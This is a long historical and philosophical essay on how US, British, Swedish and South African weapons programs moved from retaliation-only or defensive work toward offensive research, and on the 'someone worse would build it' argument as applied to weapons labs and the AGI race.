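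The US government acquired germ weapons before it loosened its retaliation-only policy. In October 1950 the defense secretary approved continuing the germ program, largely because of the Soviet threat and a belief that the North Koreans and Chinese would use such weapons. A production facility opened at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, the next year, and the Air Force got a bomb for spreading crop disease. Franz and colleagues call this the first limited retaliatory capability and the first peacetime production of germ weapons by the United States. By 1955 Pine Bluff was also producing stocks of the bacteria that cause brucellosis and tularemia in people.

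The National Security Council, the President's committee of senior foreign-policy and military officials, took up the rule on 27 February 1956 while reviewing a draft of the country's basic security policy. Members argued at length over paragraph 11, on nuclear weapons. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted the forces to be free to use them, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned that the country would lose its allies if their use were automatic.

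Paragraph 12, on chemical, germ and radiological weapons, attracted much less attention. Arthur Flemming, who ran the Office of Defense Mobilization, asked whether the old policy had been retaliation only and whether the paragraph changed it. President Eisenhower replied that the paragraph's main purpose was to encourage research and development. His national security assistant, Dillon Anderson, confirmed both of Flemming's points. Eisenhower then said the paragraph was fine as written.

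Under the National Security Council's *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy* (15 March 1956), American forces would "be prepared to use chemical and bacteriological weapons in general war", meaning all-out war with the Soviet Union, if this made the forces more effective. The President would still decide whether to use the weapons, but he no longer had to wait for an enemy to use them first.

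The draft included radiological weapons, which would spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, twice told the Council that the country had none and that he knew of no need for any. The final text does not mention radiological weapons. The Council gave wider permission only for the weapons the United States was already making.

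The record is fairly clear about who approved the change, but not about who wanted it most. Anderson traced the nuclear paragraph to a committee in the Defense Department. Nobody at the meeting took credit for the paragraph on gas and germs, or argued that the country needed to use these weapons first. Eisenhower's explanation suggests that the Council gave up the retaliation-only rule because it was hindering people who wanted to develop the weapons. It is hard to get money and attention for a weapon that the forces expect never to use.

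One could defend the change as an honest revision, because the Council already planned to use nuclear weapons in a general war, and it made little sense to allow a hydrogen bomb while forbidding tear gas or mustard gas. The Soviet Union also announced in 1956 that future wars would involve chemical and biological weapons. That threat justified a larger stock for retaliation, which the old rule already allowed, but didn't by itself justify first use. The men with authority over the policy did at least make a decision, though with very little discussion. In 1944, nobody reviewed the atomic bomb project when the German threat disappeared.

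### From general war to any war

The words "in general war" stayed in the policy for about two years. In May 1957 Gordon Gray, Flemming's successor, asked the Council whether it was wise to rule out chemical and germ weapons in smaller conflicts. He also put forward a proposal to add the word "produce". Radford saw no need for either change. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 325th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957), he said that a commander who wanted such weapons in a local war could ask for authority at the time. Eisenhower also left the text unchanged, reasoning that being prepared to use the weapons already implied making some.

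Under both answers, the written limit was less strict than it looked, and the May 1958 policy removed it. The United States would now be prepared to use chemical and biological weapons in a war of any size, wherever they made its forces more effective.

Yet in July 1959 Eisenhower described the policy as if it had not changed. He told the Council that the government had always made sure of a good defence first, and then of having enough gas and germ weapons to retaliate. He said he had lived with this policy since 1918. Mauroni notes that this contradicts the 1956 decision. Eisenhower may have been thinking of what he himself would do as president, but his written policy no longer required his successors to do the same.

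Maurice Stans, the budget director, had prompted the discussion by saying that the country was spending too much on these weapons if it did not intend to use them, and too little if it did. He wanted no more purchases until the policy was clear, and proposed that the President should approve stockpiling as well as use. James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, objected if this would discourage research, because chemicals that disabled people temporarily looked very promising. The Council kept the existing paragraph and asked the Defense Department for a presentation.

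Stans's question exposes a weakness in any retaliation-only policy. A stockpile that works perfectly as a deterrent is never used, so it looks like a waste of money, and its supporters then have to find other uses for it.

### Looking for a weapon to use "respectably"

At the Defense Department's presentation on 18 February 1960, its research director, Herbert York, said that the Soviet stockpile was four times the size of the American one and that most Soviet agents were lethal. He proposed that the United States instead pursue what he called controlled temporary incapacitation, using chemicals and germs that could leave people ill, paralysed, confused or unwilling to fight until they recovered. York thought researchers might be on the way to discovering something revolutionary. The department wanted to triple its $50 million annual budget for chemical and biological warfare by 1965.

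General Lyman Lemnitzer, the Army chief of staff, then described three imaginary operations:

- Communist forces have seized parts of a friendly country. Aircraft spread a virus that causes a form of encephalitis, and parachutists land three days later, when soldiers and civilians alike are ill. Two medium bombers could cover the area on his map.
- A mob is marching on a government. Helicopters disperse it with tear gas.
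- Guerrillas hold several thousand American and British civilians. An aircraft sprays a chemical that prostrates everyone in the area within five minutes and for twelve hours, and troops rescue the hostages.

The enemy had not used gas or germs first in any of these cases. Lemnitzer said that he had shown only offensive uses and had assumed surprise, and that lethal agents could be used in the same way.

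Eisenhower called incapacitating agents a splendid idea but saw a great difficulty in using them, because an enemy would probably accuse the United States of germ warfare and retaliate with lethal weapons, against which American troops lacked proper protection. He also thought that chemical and biological weapons were less discriminating than a bullet. General Nathan Twining, now chairman of the Joint Chiefs, agreed about the risk of retaliation and suggested publicizing how harmless the agents were. George Kistiakowsky, who had replaced Killian, wanted to separate tear gas, which police everywhere used, from biological weapons, which nobody accepted. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, strongly agreed and wanted the country to present its incapacitating agents as something like tear gas. He thought it needed one "which we could use respectably".

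Mauroni considers Eisenhower's worry a poor reason for giving up useful tools, because the worry depends on other countries failing to see the difference between lethal and non-lethal weapons. But soldiers under a cloud of unknown gas can't easily tell which kind it is. The difference was unclear even inside the American government. That July, Gerard Smith, head of policy planning at the State Department, wrote to Secretary of State Christian Herter about the policy. He gave nerve gas as an example of a non-lethal agent and noted that the department had no detailed information on the military's plans for chemical and biological weapons (*Memorandum From Smith (S/P) to Herter*).

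Smith's memo concerned a draft Council action that would excuse some agents from the President's approval. Herter agreed on the understanding that the forces could use riot control agents, such as tear gas, in appropriate military operations without asking the President first. The limits had changed as follows over ten years:

| Date | When the United States could use the weapons | Who had to approve |
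|---|---|---|
| February 1950 (gas) | After an enemy had used gas | The President |
| March 1956 | In general war, if militarily effective | The President |
| May 1958 | In any war, if militarily effective | The President |
| July 1960 (draft) | The same | The President, except for riot control agents, smoke and incendiaries |

Research on incapacitating agents continued under President Kennedy, who wanted more options between doing nothing and nuclear war. In the mid-1960s American spokesmen began to say that the United States would not be the first to use *lethal* chemical or biological weapons. Wright suggests they were responding to criticism of American actions in Vietnam. With this wording, the United States restored part of its old promise but could still be the first to use any agent that could pass as non-lethal.

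### Tear gas in Vietnam

Tear gas was the only one of these anti-personnel agents that the United States later used on a large scale in war. When reporters revealed in March 1965 that South Vietnamese forces had used American-supplied riot gases, officials in Washington defended the gases as humane. They said that police used the same agents on crowds, and that gas would spare civilians when guerrillas mixed with them. This argument was close to Lemnitzer's second example, and it is reasonable when applied to a crowd, since most people would rather be tear-gassed than shot.

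Soldiers soon began using tear gas for another purpose, to drive enemy fighters out of tunnels and bunkers that were dangerous to enter and hard to destroy. In September 1965 a Marine commander used it to clear tunnels where civilians were also hiding, and senior commanders then obtained permission to use it in ordinary combat. At first, clearing a tunnel with gas could save the people inside from a grenade. Later, troops also used gas to force fighters into the open, where bullets, shells and bombs could kill them. The comparison with police work no longer fitted, because the gas, though still non-lethal itself, was now helping troops kill people.

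The humane argument had made tear gas acceptable only for a particular purpose, but the military treated it as permission to use the gas in general. A limit based on the type of agent is easy to check, because anyone can read the label on a canister, but it doesn't control what soldiers use the agent for.

Other governments objected, and in 1969 the UN General Assembly affirmed that the Geneva Protocol covered any chemical agent of warfare used for its direct toxic effects on people, animals or plants. According to Wright, only the United States, Australia and Portugal voted against. When President Nixon gave up biological weapons that November, he also renounced first use of lethal and incapacitating chemicals, but the government did not count tear gas or herbicides among them. The United States lost little by giving up incapacitating chemicals, since the only one in its arsenal, BZ, was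 expensive and unreliable. The government kept tear gas because it was cheap and useful.

President Ford limited the use of tear gas in war in Executive Order 11850 of April 1975, as the United States ratified the Geneva Protocol. The order renounced first use of riot control agents in war except "in defensive military modes to save lives". Its examples include controlling rioting prisoners of war, responding to attacks in which the enemy uses civilians as a screen, and rescuing downed aircrews. The President must approve any such use in advance. The order reversed the 1960 exemption and allowed tear gas only for certain purposes, which excluded driving fighters out of bunkers to be killed. It came at the end of the Vietnam War, when the military no longer needed tear gas there, and it did not restore a full retaliation-only rule.

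### Britain's move away from germ weapons

Britain started from much the same position as the United States in 1945 but gradually moved away from offensive biological weapons. Balmer (2001) calls this movement "drift" in a chapter of *Britain and Biological Warfare* titled "The Drift of Biological Weapons Policy", which is almost the reverse of what the word means in the American case.

After the war, the British Air Staff wanted a biological bomb for use against people, ready by 1955. The Chiefs of Staff wanted to be prepared to use weapons of mass destruction, and officials feared a similar attack on Britain. In *Project Red Admiral*, a chapter named after the bomb project, Balmer (2001) describes an "offence for defence" regime in the late 1940s. Its reasoning resembled Banting's, and it gave a prominent place to the bomb, experimental plants for growing germs in bulk and outdoor trials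 with live disease agents.

The bomb did not arrive, and in 1947 officials were already writing papers about the shortage of scientists and equipment for the work. The review of *Britain and Biological Warfare* describes repeated delays over approvals, gaps in policy, shortages of money and considerable ambivalence about offensive research, none of which required anybody to oppose germ weapons on principle.

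Doubts about whether the weapon would work also pushed the program towards defence. In a 1952 report quoted in Balmer's *Biological Warfare and Scientific Expertise*, the Chiefs of Staff called the effectiveness of chemical and especially biological warfare "largely a matter of conjecture". They thought the only safe course was to assume that both were dangerous and make attacks as ineffective as possible. It is risky to base a war plan on an unproven weapon, but the possibility that an enemy has one is enough to justify protection against it. In Washington, Killian and York instead responded to the technology's immaturity by asking for more research on how to use it.

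Britain also had other weapons to spend its money on. It tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and decided to build a hydrogen bomb in 1954. Once it had a nuclear deterrent, a germ bomb that might not work added little. But the United States had far more nuclear weapons and kept its germ program, so this can't be the whole explanation. The difference may be that the Americans could afford both. They also had a working production line by the mid-1950s and needed a use for its staff and stocks, while the British had only a written requirement and had missed their target date.

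The change in Britain was never complete or final. In July 1956, four months after the Americans dropped their retaliation-only rule, a British cabinet committee gave up the country's offensive chemical weapons program. In 1963 the same committee decided that Britain should again be able to retaliate with gas. New research, fresh intelligence and pressure from NATO all contributed to the reversal. But the government acquired no new chemical weapons. By 1968 the public had found out that there was no stockpile, and officials were arguing that year over how much harm this had done.

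## Why research on defence came to include work on weapons

A government that gives up a weapon and keeps only its defences still has to decide what those defences must withstand. Assuming the worst, as the British chiefs of staff did in 1952, doesn't tell an engineer how fine a filter must be, or a doctor which vaccine to store. Threat assessment is research that makes or imitates a weapon in order to answer such questions. It can lead a defensive program into weapons work in four steps:

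1. A defence needs a known threat, because nobody can tell whether a mask or a vaccine works without testing it against something.
2. The enemy keeps its weapon secret, so the defender has only guesses and scraps of intelligence.
3. The defender fills the gap by making the weapon, or a harmless imitation of it.
4. The defender now knows how to make the weapon. Other governments may learn of this or suspect it, but they can't see the motive, and some will start similar work to protect themselves.

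People defending against germ weapons have to learn much the same things as people making them. Enemark's *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* lists how a germ causes disease, resists drugs and survives in the air as examples. It cites a 1990 essay by Jonathan King and Harlee Strauss, *The Hazards of Defensive Biological Warfare Programs*.

Some kinds of threat assessment are much less risky than others. Scientists at Los Alamos built computer models of a smallpox attack on a city, which helped officials compare vaccinating everyone with vaccinating only people at risk. The modelling broke no law, though one of the scientists admitted that the results would be useful to a terrorist. Testing a dispersal device with harmless bacteria brings a program closer to having a weapon than modelling does, and creating a more dangerous germ brings it closer still.

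### Sweden's research on protection against the bomb

Sweden's defence research institute, FOA, began studying nuclear weapons in 1945, soon after the bombing of Japan. According to *Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter, 2001), a history based on declassified archives, its main aim was to learn how the country could protect itself. But the institute also wanted to know from the start whether Sweden could build a bomb, so its weapons work did not simply grow out of its defensive work. The Swedish case is useful mainly because parliament later tried to allow defensive research while forbidding research on building weapons.

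By 1958 the governing Social Democrats were divided over whether Sweden should build a nuclear bomb. The institute prepared one program in case parliament approved a bomb and another in case it refused. It estimated that the device program, which would lead to a bomb, needed 395 people and about 120 million kronor. The protection program needed 283 people and 100 million kronor, only a sixth less money. It also included producing plutonium, though not necessarily of weapons grade. In July parliament chose the protection program and ruled out research aimed directly at designing weapons.

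The institute asked so much partly because the Swedish forces needed to know what an attacker's nuclear weapons could do so that they could plan tactics, build shelters and design tanks. The government also wanted "freedom of action", the ability to choose a bomb later without having lost much time. Research could preserve that choice only if it taught the Swedes something about building a bomb.

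In September 1959 the institute asked AB Atomenergi, the company developing Sweden's civilian reactors, to study the technical and economic conditions for producing weapons-grade plutonium. Jonter thinks the technical half of this request could be justified, since people who want to protect themselves from a weapon need to know its properties. He doubts that the economic half could be. A defender has no obvious need to know what an enemy's bomb would cost to make at home.

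The government tried to tighten the rule in 1960. It refused the institute 5.6 million kronor for work on bomb design, and issued a directive against research meant to provide technical and economic information for making or testing nuclear weapons. That spring and summer Atomenergi delivered its reports anyway, with detailed costs and staffing for a Swedish plutonium factory. The institute also told the head of the army how narrow a nuclear artillery shell could be. In 1962 a working group estimated the cost of a force of 100 nuclear weapons in a report for the Supreme Commander. The directive did not bind the Supreme Commander, and the institute was closely involved in the study.

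From the 1962/63 budget year, the ban no longer appeared in the institute's instructions. The reason is not known. Olof Forssberg, a defence ministry lawyer who investigated the affair for the government in 1987, thought the ban had been hard to reconcile with freedom of action. He concluded that the institute had never broken the rules, contradicting the journalist Christer Larsson's earlier claim that a small circle of ministers, officers and scientists had deceived parliament.

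Jonter takes a position between them. He finds that the institute overstepped its limits at least twice between 1958 and 1962, and that the government probably adopted the term "protection research" to escape criticism. He doesn't accept that parliament was deceived, because its defence committee had the right to read the secret papers. But most members never saw them. Secrecy let the government tell the public that the research was for protection, while officers and a few politicians could read estimates for a plutonium factory.

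Sweden's design work ended when the government gave up the option of a bomb. The United States was selling enriched uranium cheaply, on condition that it could inspect how buyers used it, and Sweden's civilian reactors no longer suited a weapons program. In 1966 the government refused to pay for further preparations, and in 1968 it signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Research on blast, heat and shelter continued. Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, finds that by then Sweden could have produced weapons within a few years, and credits public opposition, American pressure and stronger international norms with ending the plans. Nobody had found a better definition of protection, but the definition mattered much less once the country no longer wanted a bomb.

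### Project Coast

South Africa's chemical and biological program, Project Coast, began in 1981. Its official justification was that Soviet-supplied Cuban and Angolan forces might use chemical weapons against South African troops in Angola. An army doctor, Wouter Basson, ran the program through front companies that looked like private businesses. Chandré Gould and Peter Folb describe the program in *Project Coast* (2002), a history for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

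The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated abuses committed under apartheid, held hearings on the program in 1998. Scientists testified that Roodeplaat Research Laboratories, one of the program's front companies, had made poisons for killing individuals. A list of its deliveries from 1989 includes contaminated food, drink and cigarettes. South African troops had left Angola in August 1988, and Cuba agreed that December to withdraw its own. The laboratory was therefore supplying poisons for assassination just as the threat that justified the program was disappearing.

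These dates suggest drift, but other evidence suggests a pretext. South African officers knew that neighbouring Rhodesia's security forces had used poisons against guerrillas in the late 1970s, and one of Project Coast's aims was to disrupt enemies of the state. It is also hard to see how testing gas masks could have led to poisoned cigarettes. Threat assessment may explain why a laboratory keeps a small amount of poison, but not why it hides the poison in food or cigarettes.

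Still, the program included work on protective equipment, and an army fighting Soviet-armed forces had some reason to fear gas. The commission found that senior commanders, including the surgeon general, Niel Knobel, had approved large sums for work they neither understood nor tried to understand. They could have sincerely believed that the program was defensive, but whoever ordered the poisons could not have thought they were protective. Most plausibly, the defensive justification was honest for part of Project Coast and a pretext for the rest. In 2002 a court acquitted Basson, who ran the program, of charges that included murder and fraud.

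Secrecy mattered more in South Africa than in Sweden, where a parliamentary committee could at least ask for the files. Front companies hid the work from the public, and Basson was almost the only person who understood the whole program. His superiors depended on him to tell them whether it was still defensive.

### An exception in a secret memorandum

American officials wrote the need for threat assessment into policy on 25 November 1969, the day President Nixon renounced germ weapons. The National Security Council's top-secret *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) confined the biological program to research and development for defence, but made an exception that let scientists study "offensive aspects" of germ weapons when they had to do so to work out which defences the country needed.

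The memorandum did not explain which offensive aspects were necessary. A committee of senior officials was to review the program every year, but nobody had to approve individual experiments against a written standard. The agencies that wanted to do the research therefore had to interpret the exception themselves.

A study prepared for Nixon's decision had offered some guidance, but none of it went into the memorandum. According to the study, which Leitenberg quotes in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, even a purely defensive program would need some offensive research but would concentrate on basic research, warning devices and medical treatment, while an offensive program would concentrate on mass production and turning germs into weapons.

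A dispute over the exception began within a year. The Army planned to move about 440 scientists from its germ weapons sites to Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and a Defense Department official said all their work would be defensive and would not need to be secret. But the Army's first list of defensive projects included producing virulent strains of new agents and then developing defences against them. One official said this sounded very much like the earlier work. Another argued that the health department's laboratories could do the work on immunization, so the military did not need to keep it.

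In 1975 another White House memorandum allowed "vulnerability studies", but according to Enemark it did not expressly permit creating new germs or weapon techniques. As late as January 2002, a public Defense Department statement claimed that the government had ceased "all offensive biological research" in 1969, although Nixon's memorandum had not required that.

### The Army's promise in 1989

The dispute returned in 1984, when the Army asked for money to build a large chamber at Dugway for testing airborne germs. Senator James Sasser worried that the Army could also use it to develop weapons. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger denied any such purpose, but said that to be sure its protective systems worked, the country must "challenge them with known or suspected Soviet agents". The Senate rejected the chamber, mainly out of concern about accidents.

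Outsiders had little success in judging from the contents of the research whether it was defensive or offensive. Charles Piller and Keith Yamamoto examined 329 biotechnology projects that the Defense Department had funded between 1980 and 1986, and picked out 86 that seemed most offensive. Leitenberg repeatedly asked what criteria they had used but could not find out. He points out that a manager could justify the many projects on defeating vaccines as tests of whether American vaccines worked.

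The Army made a much clearer commitment in an environmental impact statement in 1989. *Defending Against Biodefence* (Rosenberg, 2003) quotes the statement's assurance that the program "does not include the development of any weapons, even defensive ones". The Army also said it would not try to develop new disease-causing organisms. The work would be unclassified, although the Army could keep results secret if they exposed weaknesses in American defences. The statement listed every laboratory and contractor involved.

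That May, Colonel David Huxsoll, who commanded the Army's medical laboratory for germ defence, told a Senate committee how he distinguished defensive work from offensive work. He said the basic research is much the same, but vaccine makers then weaken or kill the germ, while weapon makers try to make it more virulent, keep it stable and spread it. He called the weapon makers' tasks clearly prohibited and said it would be absurd to create disease-causing organisms just to test therapies. Leitenberg notes that the Defense Department must have cleared this testimony in advance.

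### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

In September 2001 the reporters Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad revealed in the *New York Times* that American agencies had been running three secret threat assessment projects. Almost everything publicly known about the projects comes from their reporting.

| Project | Agency | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision | Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | Built a Soviet-model germ bomblet and tested it with harmless bacteria |
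| Bacchus | Defense Threat Reduction Agency | Built a small germ factory from commercial equipment, to see whether anyone would notice, and made harmless bacteria in it |
| Jefferson | Defense Intelligence Agency | Planned to reproduce a Russian strain of anthrax, to see whether it defeated the American vaccine |

Clear Vision is hard to reconcile with the Army's promise that the program developed no weapons, although CIA officials said that the bomblets had no fuses and so were not working weapons. But the promise covered only the Defense Department's declared biodefence program, which did not include the CIA. The other two agencies belonged to the Defense Department, but their projects were also outside the declared program. The Army's own medical laboratory had decided not to reproduce the Russian strain because doing so might violate the Biological Weapons Convention, and another agency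 took up the idea instead. The promise may therefore have stayed true of the declared program even though the government as a whole went beyond it.

According to Leitenberg, only one of the three projects, Clear Vision, reached the National Security Council. Officials from several agencies approved it as defensive, although a State Department lawyer objected. The council official responsible for chemical and biological weapons had not heard of the other two. The United States left all three out of the yearly declarations that members of the convention exchange. The Defense Department gave final approval for the modified anthrax in mid-October 2001, weeks after the newspaper report.

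Secrecy made the projects look worse than they may have been. A government that announces it is testing a copy of a Soviet bomblet with harmless bacteria can explain why in advance and invite observers. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director in the Soviet germ weapons program, said that the United States should do such work openly or not at all, because others would otherwise accuse it of cheating on the treaty. The tests might have revealed what worried American planners, which is a fair reason to hide some results but not to hide the existence of the work from the official who was supposed to oversee it.

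### Where critics and defenders draw the line

Of the three projects, Jefferson was the easiest to justify. Russian scientists had described their vaccine-resistant strain in a journal in 1997, and Russia had promised to share a sample but then refused. American soldiers were relying on a vaccine that might not work against it. The plan was to make a gram or less. Weinberger's argument for testing defences against known or suspected agents applies well here, and Enemark, though generally critical, thinks Jefferson is probably more fairly read as permissible.

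Enemark objects much more strongly to inventing a germ that nobody is known to have. Germs can be modified in so many ways that a defence against one modification may be useless against the one an enemy chooses. The arms control scholar Jonathan Tucker uses the term "mirror-imaging" for the related mistake of assuming that an enemy would solve a technical problem the way one's own scientists would. Enemark warns that a country guided by what its planners imagine could end up in an arms race with itself.

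Supporters of this research can reply that waiting for proof of a new weapon may mean waiting until someone uses it. This is a serious argument when the defence takes years to develop. It would be stronger if researchers could learn much about other imagined germs by making one of them.

Rosenberg would draw the line further back. She published a draft code of conduct, written by a group of non-governmental organizations, that would prohibit these activities:

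- building devices designed to spread germs as weapons, for any purpose;
- creating new agents for threat assessment, even by changing a single gene;
- preparing live agents as weapons, except in rare cases, at laboratory-bench scale and with a public declaration;
- hiding the type or location of defensive work, though governments could still keep results confidential.

Rosenberg doubts that work like Clear Vision would change how anyone responded to an attack, because defenders should assume the worst anyway. This seems right for emergency services, which would treat the sick the same way whatever had spread the disease. The argument is less convincing for detector designers, who may need to know how a cloud of germs behaves.

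Leitenberg found single pieces of basic research too hard to classify. He thinks a plausible boundary is the point at which someone combines an agent with a munition or a device for spreading it, presumably even if the test uses a harmless substitute for the agent. That boundary would rule out Clear Vision. He would also keep intelligence agencies out of biodefence, because their secrecy creates suspicion and their record is poor. In 1975 it emerged that the CIA had kept a collection of germs and toxins after Nixon ordered their destruction.

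Defenders of threat assessment often say that testing a bulletproof vest requires a bullet. Leitenberg answers that bullets already exist and are legal. The comparison also leaves out what people learn by making a weapon, and that knowledge is the main danger when the weapon is a new pathogen.

The critics' rule on delivery devices is the easiest to apply, because an inspector can recognise a bomblet without guessing what its maker intended. A rule against new germs is harder because someone must decide which threats count as known, and much of the evidence for that will be secret.

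### American biodefence after 2001

Soon after the *New York Times* report, someone sent anthrax through the American mail and killed five people. This attack did the most to expand the defensive program. Enemark reports that annual federal spending on biodefence rose from $414 million in 2001 to $7.6 billion in 2005. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist in that program, Bruce Ivins of the Army's medical laboratory for germ defence, who killed himself in 2008 before any trial. *Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2012), a page by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, still described the source as unknown.

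The expansion included a new centre for studying biological threats at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the former home of the germ weapons program. In 2004 its deputy director, George Korch, summarized its tasks in threat assessment as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse". Enemark observes that the same words could describe an offensive program. A year later the State Department accused China of keeping part of an offensive program, citing published Chinese studies of how airborne bacteria and viruses behave. American officials were then planning similar research at home.

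Some work also went beyond known threats. In 2003 government-funded scientists in Saint Louis repeated an Australian experiment that had made a mouse virus more dangerous, and found that drugs could treat the infected mice. That work had a clear defensive use. The scientists then made the same kind of change to a related virus that can infect people, reportedly to learn how hard it would be to modify smallpox in the same way. In 1989 Huxsoll had called it absurd to create such organisms merely to test treatments.

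The US government's first attempt at wider oversight did little about secret work. After a 2003 report by the National Academy of Sciences, the government set up a board to advise on biological research that people could misuse. Leitenberg objected that the board would have no real authority and could not consider classified research, where he expected the most troubling projects to be. By 2012 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warned that secrecy in biodefence was growing in the United States and elsewhere, and that American research seemed to be encouraging other countries to do more.

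Later American rules focused more on what an experiment might produce. In 2014 the government paused funding for some experiments expected to make influenza and certain coronaviruses more dangerous, and in 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case review by the health department. A White House policy of 2024 extended oversight of such work to all federal funding agencies. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful, until officials had written a new policy. These rules are closer to Huxsoll's approach, because a more virulent germ is dangerous even if its maker wants only to test a vaccine. But they do not cover projects like Clear Vision, which needed no dangerous germ.

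Canada has tried to reassure outsiders by letting a review committee, the BCDRC, inspect its chemical and biological defence work and publish the results. The BCDRC's *2021 Annual Report* (2022) found no evidence against the claim that the work was purely defensive. This is not proof, and the defence ministry pays for the committee, but the committee's public reports go back to 1991. The BCDRC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that Canada must equip and train its forces against such weapons "for as long as the threat from such weapons endures", whether the threat comes from states or, potentially, other groups. This sets a condition for ending the work, but it is hard to imagine when anyone could declare it met.

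## The argument that a worse actor would build it anyway

A government that studies a weapon for defence can say it does not intend to have the weapon. The worse-actor argument, that we should build a dangerous thing before someone less careful does, instead justifies building it, even without a plan to use it as a deterrent. Philosophers have mostly examined this reasoning in the case of one person deciding whether to take a job.

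### George and the weapons laboratory

In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams published an attack on utilitarianism, the view that we should choose whatever produces the most well-being overall. One of his examples, which appears in shortened form in *Against Utilitarianism*, concerns George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate. George is in poor health and can't find work, and the strain is harming his small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory for chemical and biological warfare. George objects to such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory's work will continue anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a rival with no scruples who will probably push the research harder.

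A utilitarian would tell George to accept, since his family would gain and the research would go more slowly. Williams objected to how utilitarians reach this answer, because they leave out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than what other people do. If George has to drop his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans change the utilitarian calculation, his actions no longer come from his own convictions. Williams called this "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity", and by integrity he meant being a whole person with projects of one's own.

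The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) explains that Williams's objection does not depend on George being wrong to take the job, so the story is not a simple counterexample. In a companion case, a traveller can save nineteen prisoners by shooting a twentieth, and Williams supposed that the utilitarian answer, to shoot, was right. He doesn't tell George to refuse, but he denies that "someone else will do it" can be the only consideration.

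Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, discussed a very similar scientist in a 1975 essay, translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). He points out that the excuse would also cover working as a hired killer or running a gas chamber, since someone else can always be found to do it. Yet the excuse is hard to refute if one judges actions by their results. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary for students, Glover accepts that an action isn't wrong if it truly makes no difference, but argues that few actions meet that condition.

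A scientist who takes the weapons job makes the field a little more respectable to colleagues who trust his judgement, and if he refuses on principle, he may make it less so. By taking the job, he also gives up the chance to do useful work, which his rival might never have looked for. If he plans to work as slowly as he can without being fired, he will have to deceive people constantly, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. Williams considered effects like these and thought they would not change the utilitarian's answer, because George is not a public figure and other chemists have probably made up their minds.

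Glover concedes that such side effects don't always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do better to accept the job. Glover is also suspicious of refusing just to avoid doing the harm oneself, because other people may suffer as a result.

Both philosophers assume that the scientist knows things governments and companies usually have to guess. George knows that a keener rival will certainly take the job if George refuses. There is also only one post, so by taking it George keeps the rival out. A government's decision is much more visible than George's, so the side effects Glover describes matter far more. If a large country starts a program, other countries are likely to notice and respond.

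### Five premises

William Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, describes how the argument works in AI. He spent three years at OpenAI on teams preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly most things a person can, and then resigned. By his definition, people are racing when they do something that would otherwise be bad for others because they think it better for the world that they win than that someone else does. To justify building the dangerous thing, they need five premises:

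1. The worse actor will build it if we don't.
2. Our building it makes that less likely, or makes the outcome less harmful.
3. We are better than they are, and will stay better.
4. We don't bring the danger forward by much.
5. We have no better option.

### Is the rival really building it?

Rivals tend to hide their plans, and frightened people tend to assume the worst. American scientists raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany, whose project never got far. In the late 1950s, the United States made a similar mistake when it overestimated the Soviet missile force.

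The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite that October. In November a group advising the President produced the Gaither Report, which warned of what became known as the missile gap. By the summer of 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade. A force of that size could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground.

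Daniel Ellsberg worked on the problem at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, putting in seventy-hour weeks during his first summer. He and another young analyst declined the generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect from it. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate found that the Soviets had four of the missiles, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had been bluffing about missile production. The Army and Navy had doubted the higher estimates, but their objections had had little influence. Officials classified the new figure above top secret, which helped the old fear persist.

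Ellsberg wrote a school essay against nuclear weapons in 1944. Szilard, who helped bring the atomic bomb to Roosevelt's attention, had earlier kept the idea of a nuclear chain reaction secret for years. Both men feared nuclear weapons, and that fear made them more willing to help build the weapons once they believed a dictatorship was ahead.

Governments can also underestimate a rival, as American officials did when they expected the first Soviet atomic bomb test to come years later than it did. Szilard's fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, given what he knew. The mistake was to treat the threat as settled instead of regularly checking whether it was still real. Saunders says that anyone who means to race China should rely on people who track data centre construction there, not on rough guesses about how fast China could build.

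### Does building first help?

George could stop his rival by taking the only job, but a country that builds a weapon first doesn't stop its rival from building one later. The American bomb of 1945 did not prevent the Soviet one of 1949. Being first helps only if the leader can use the lead to hold the rival back, or if the worst harm comes from whoever builds first.

Supporters of an AI race usually assume that the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a narrow lead would be enough. A country might need to be many steps ahead, and rivals can steal a model, copy it by training on its outputs, or sabotage the project. If they are right, there is also less reason to fear a rival that gets slightly ahead.

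### Do we stay better, and how much do we speed things up?

People who make the worse-actor argument usually judge themselves by the values they start with, but the race can change how they behave. Even George would face this pressure. His taking the job helps only if he is less zealous than his rival, and his employer would be paying him to be zealous.

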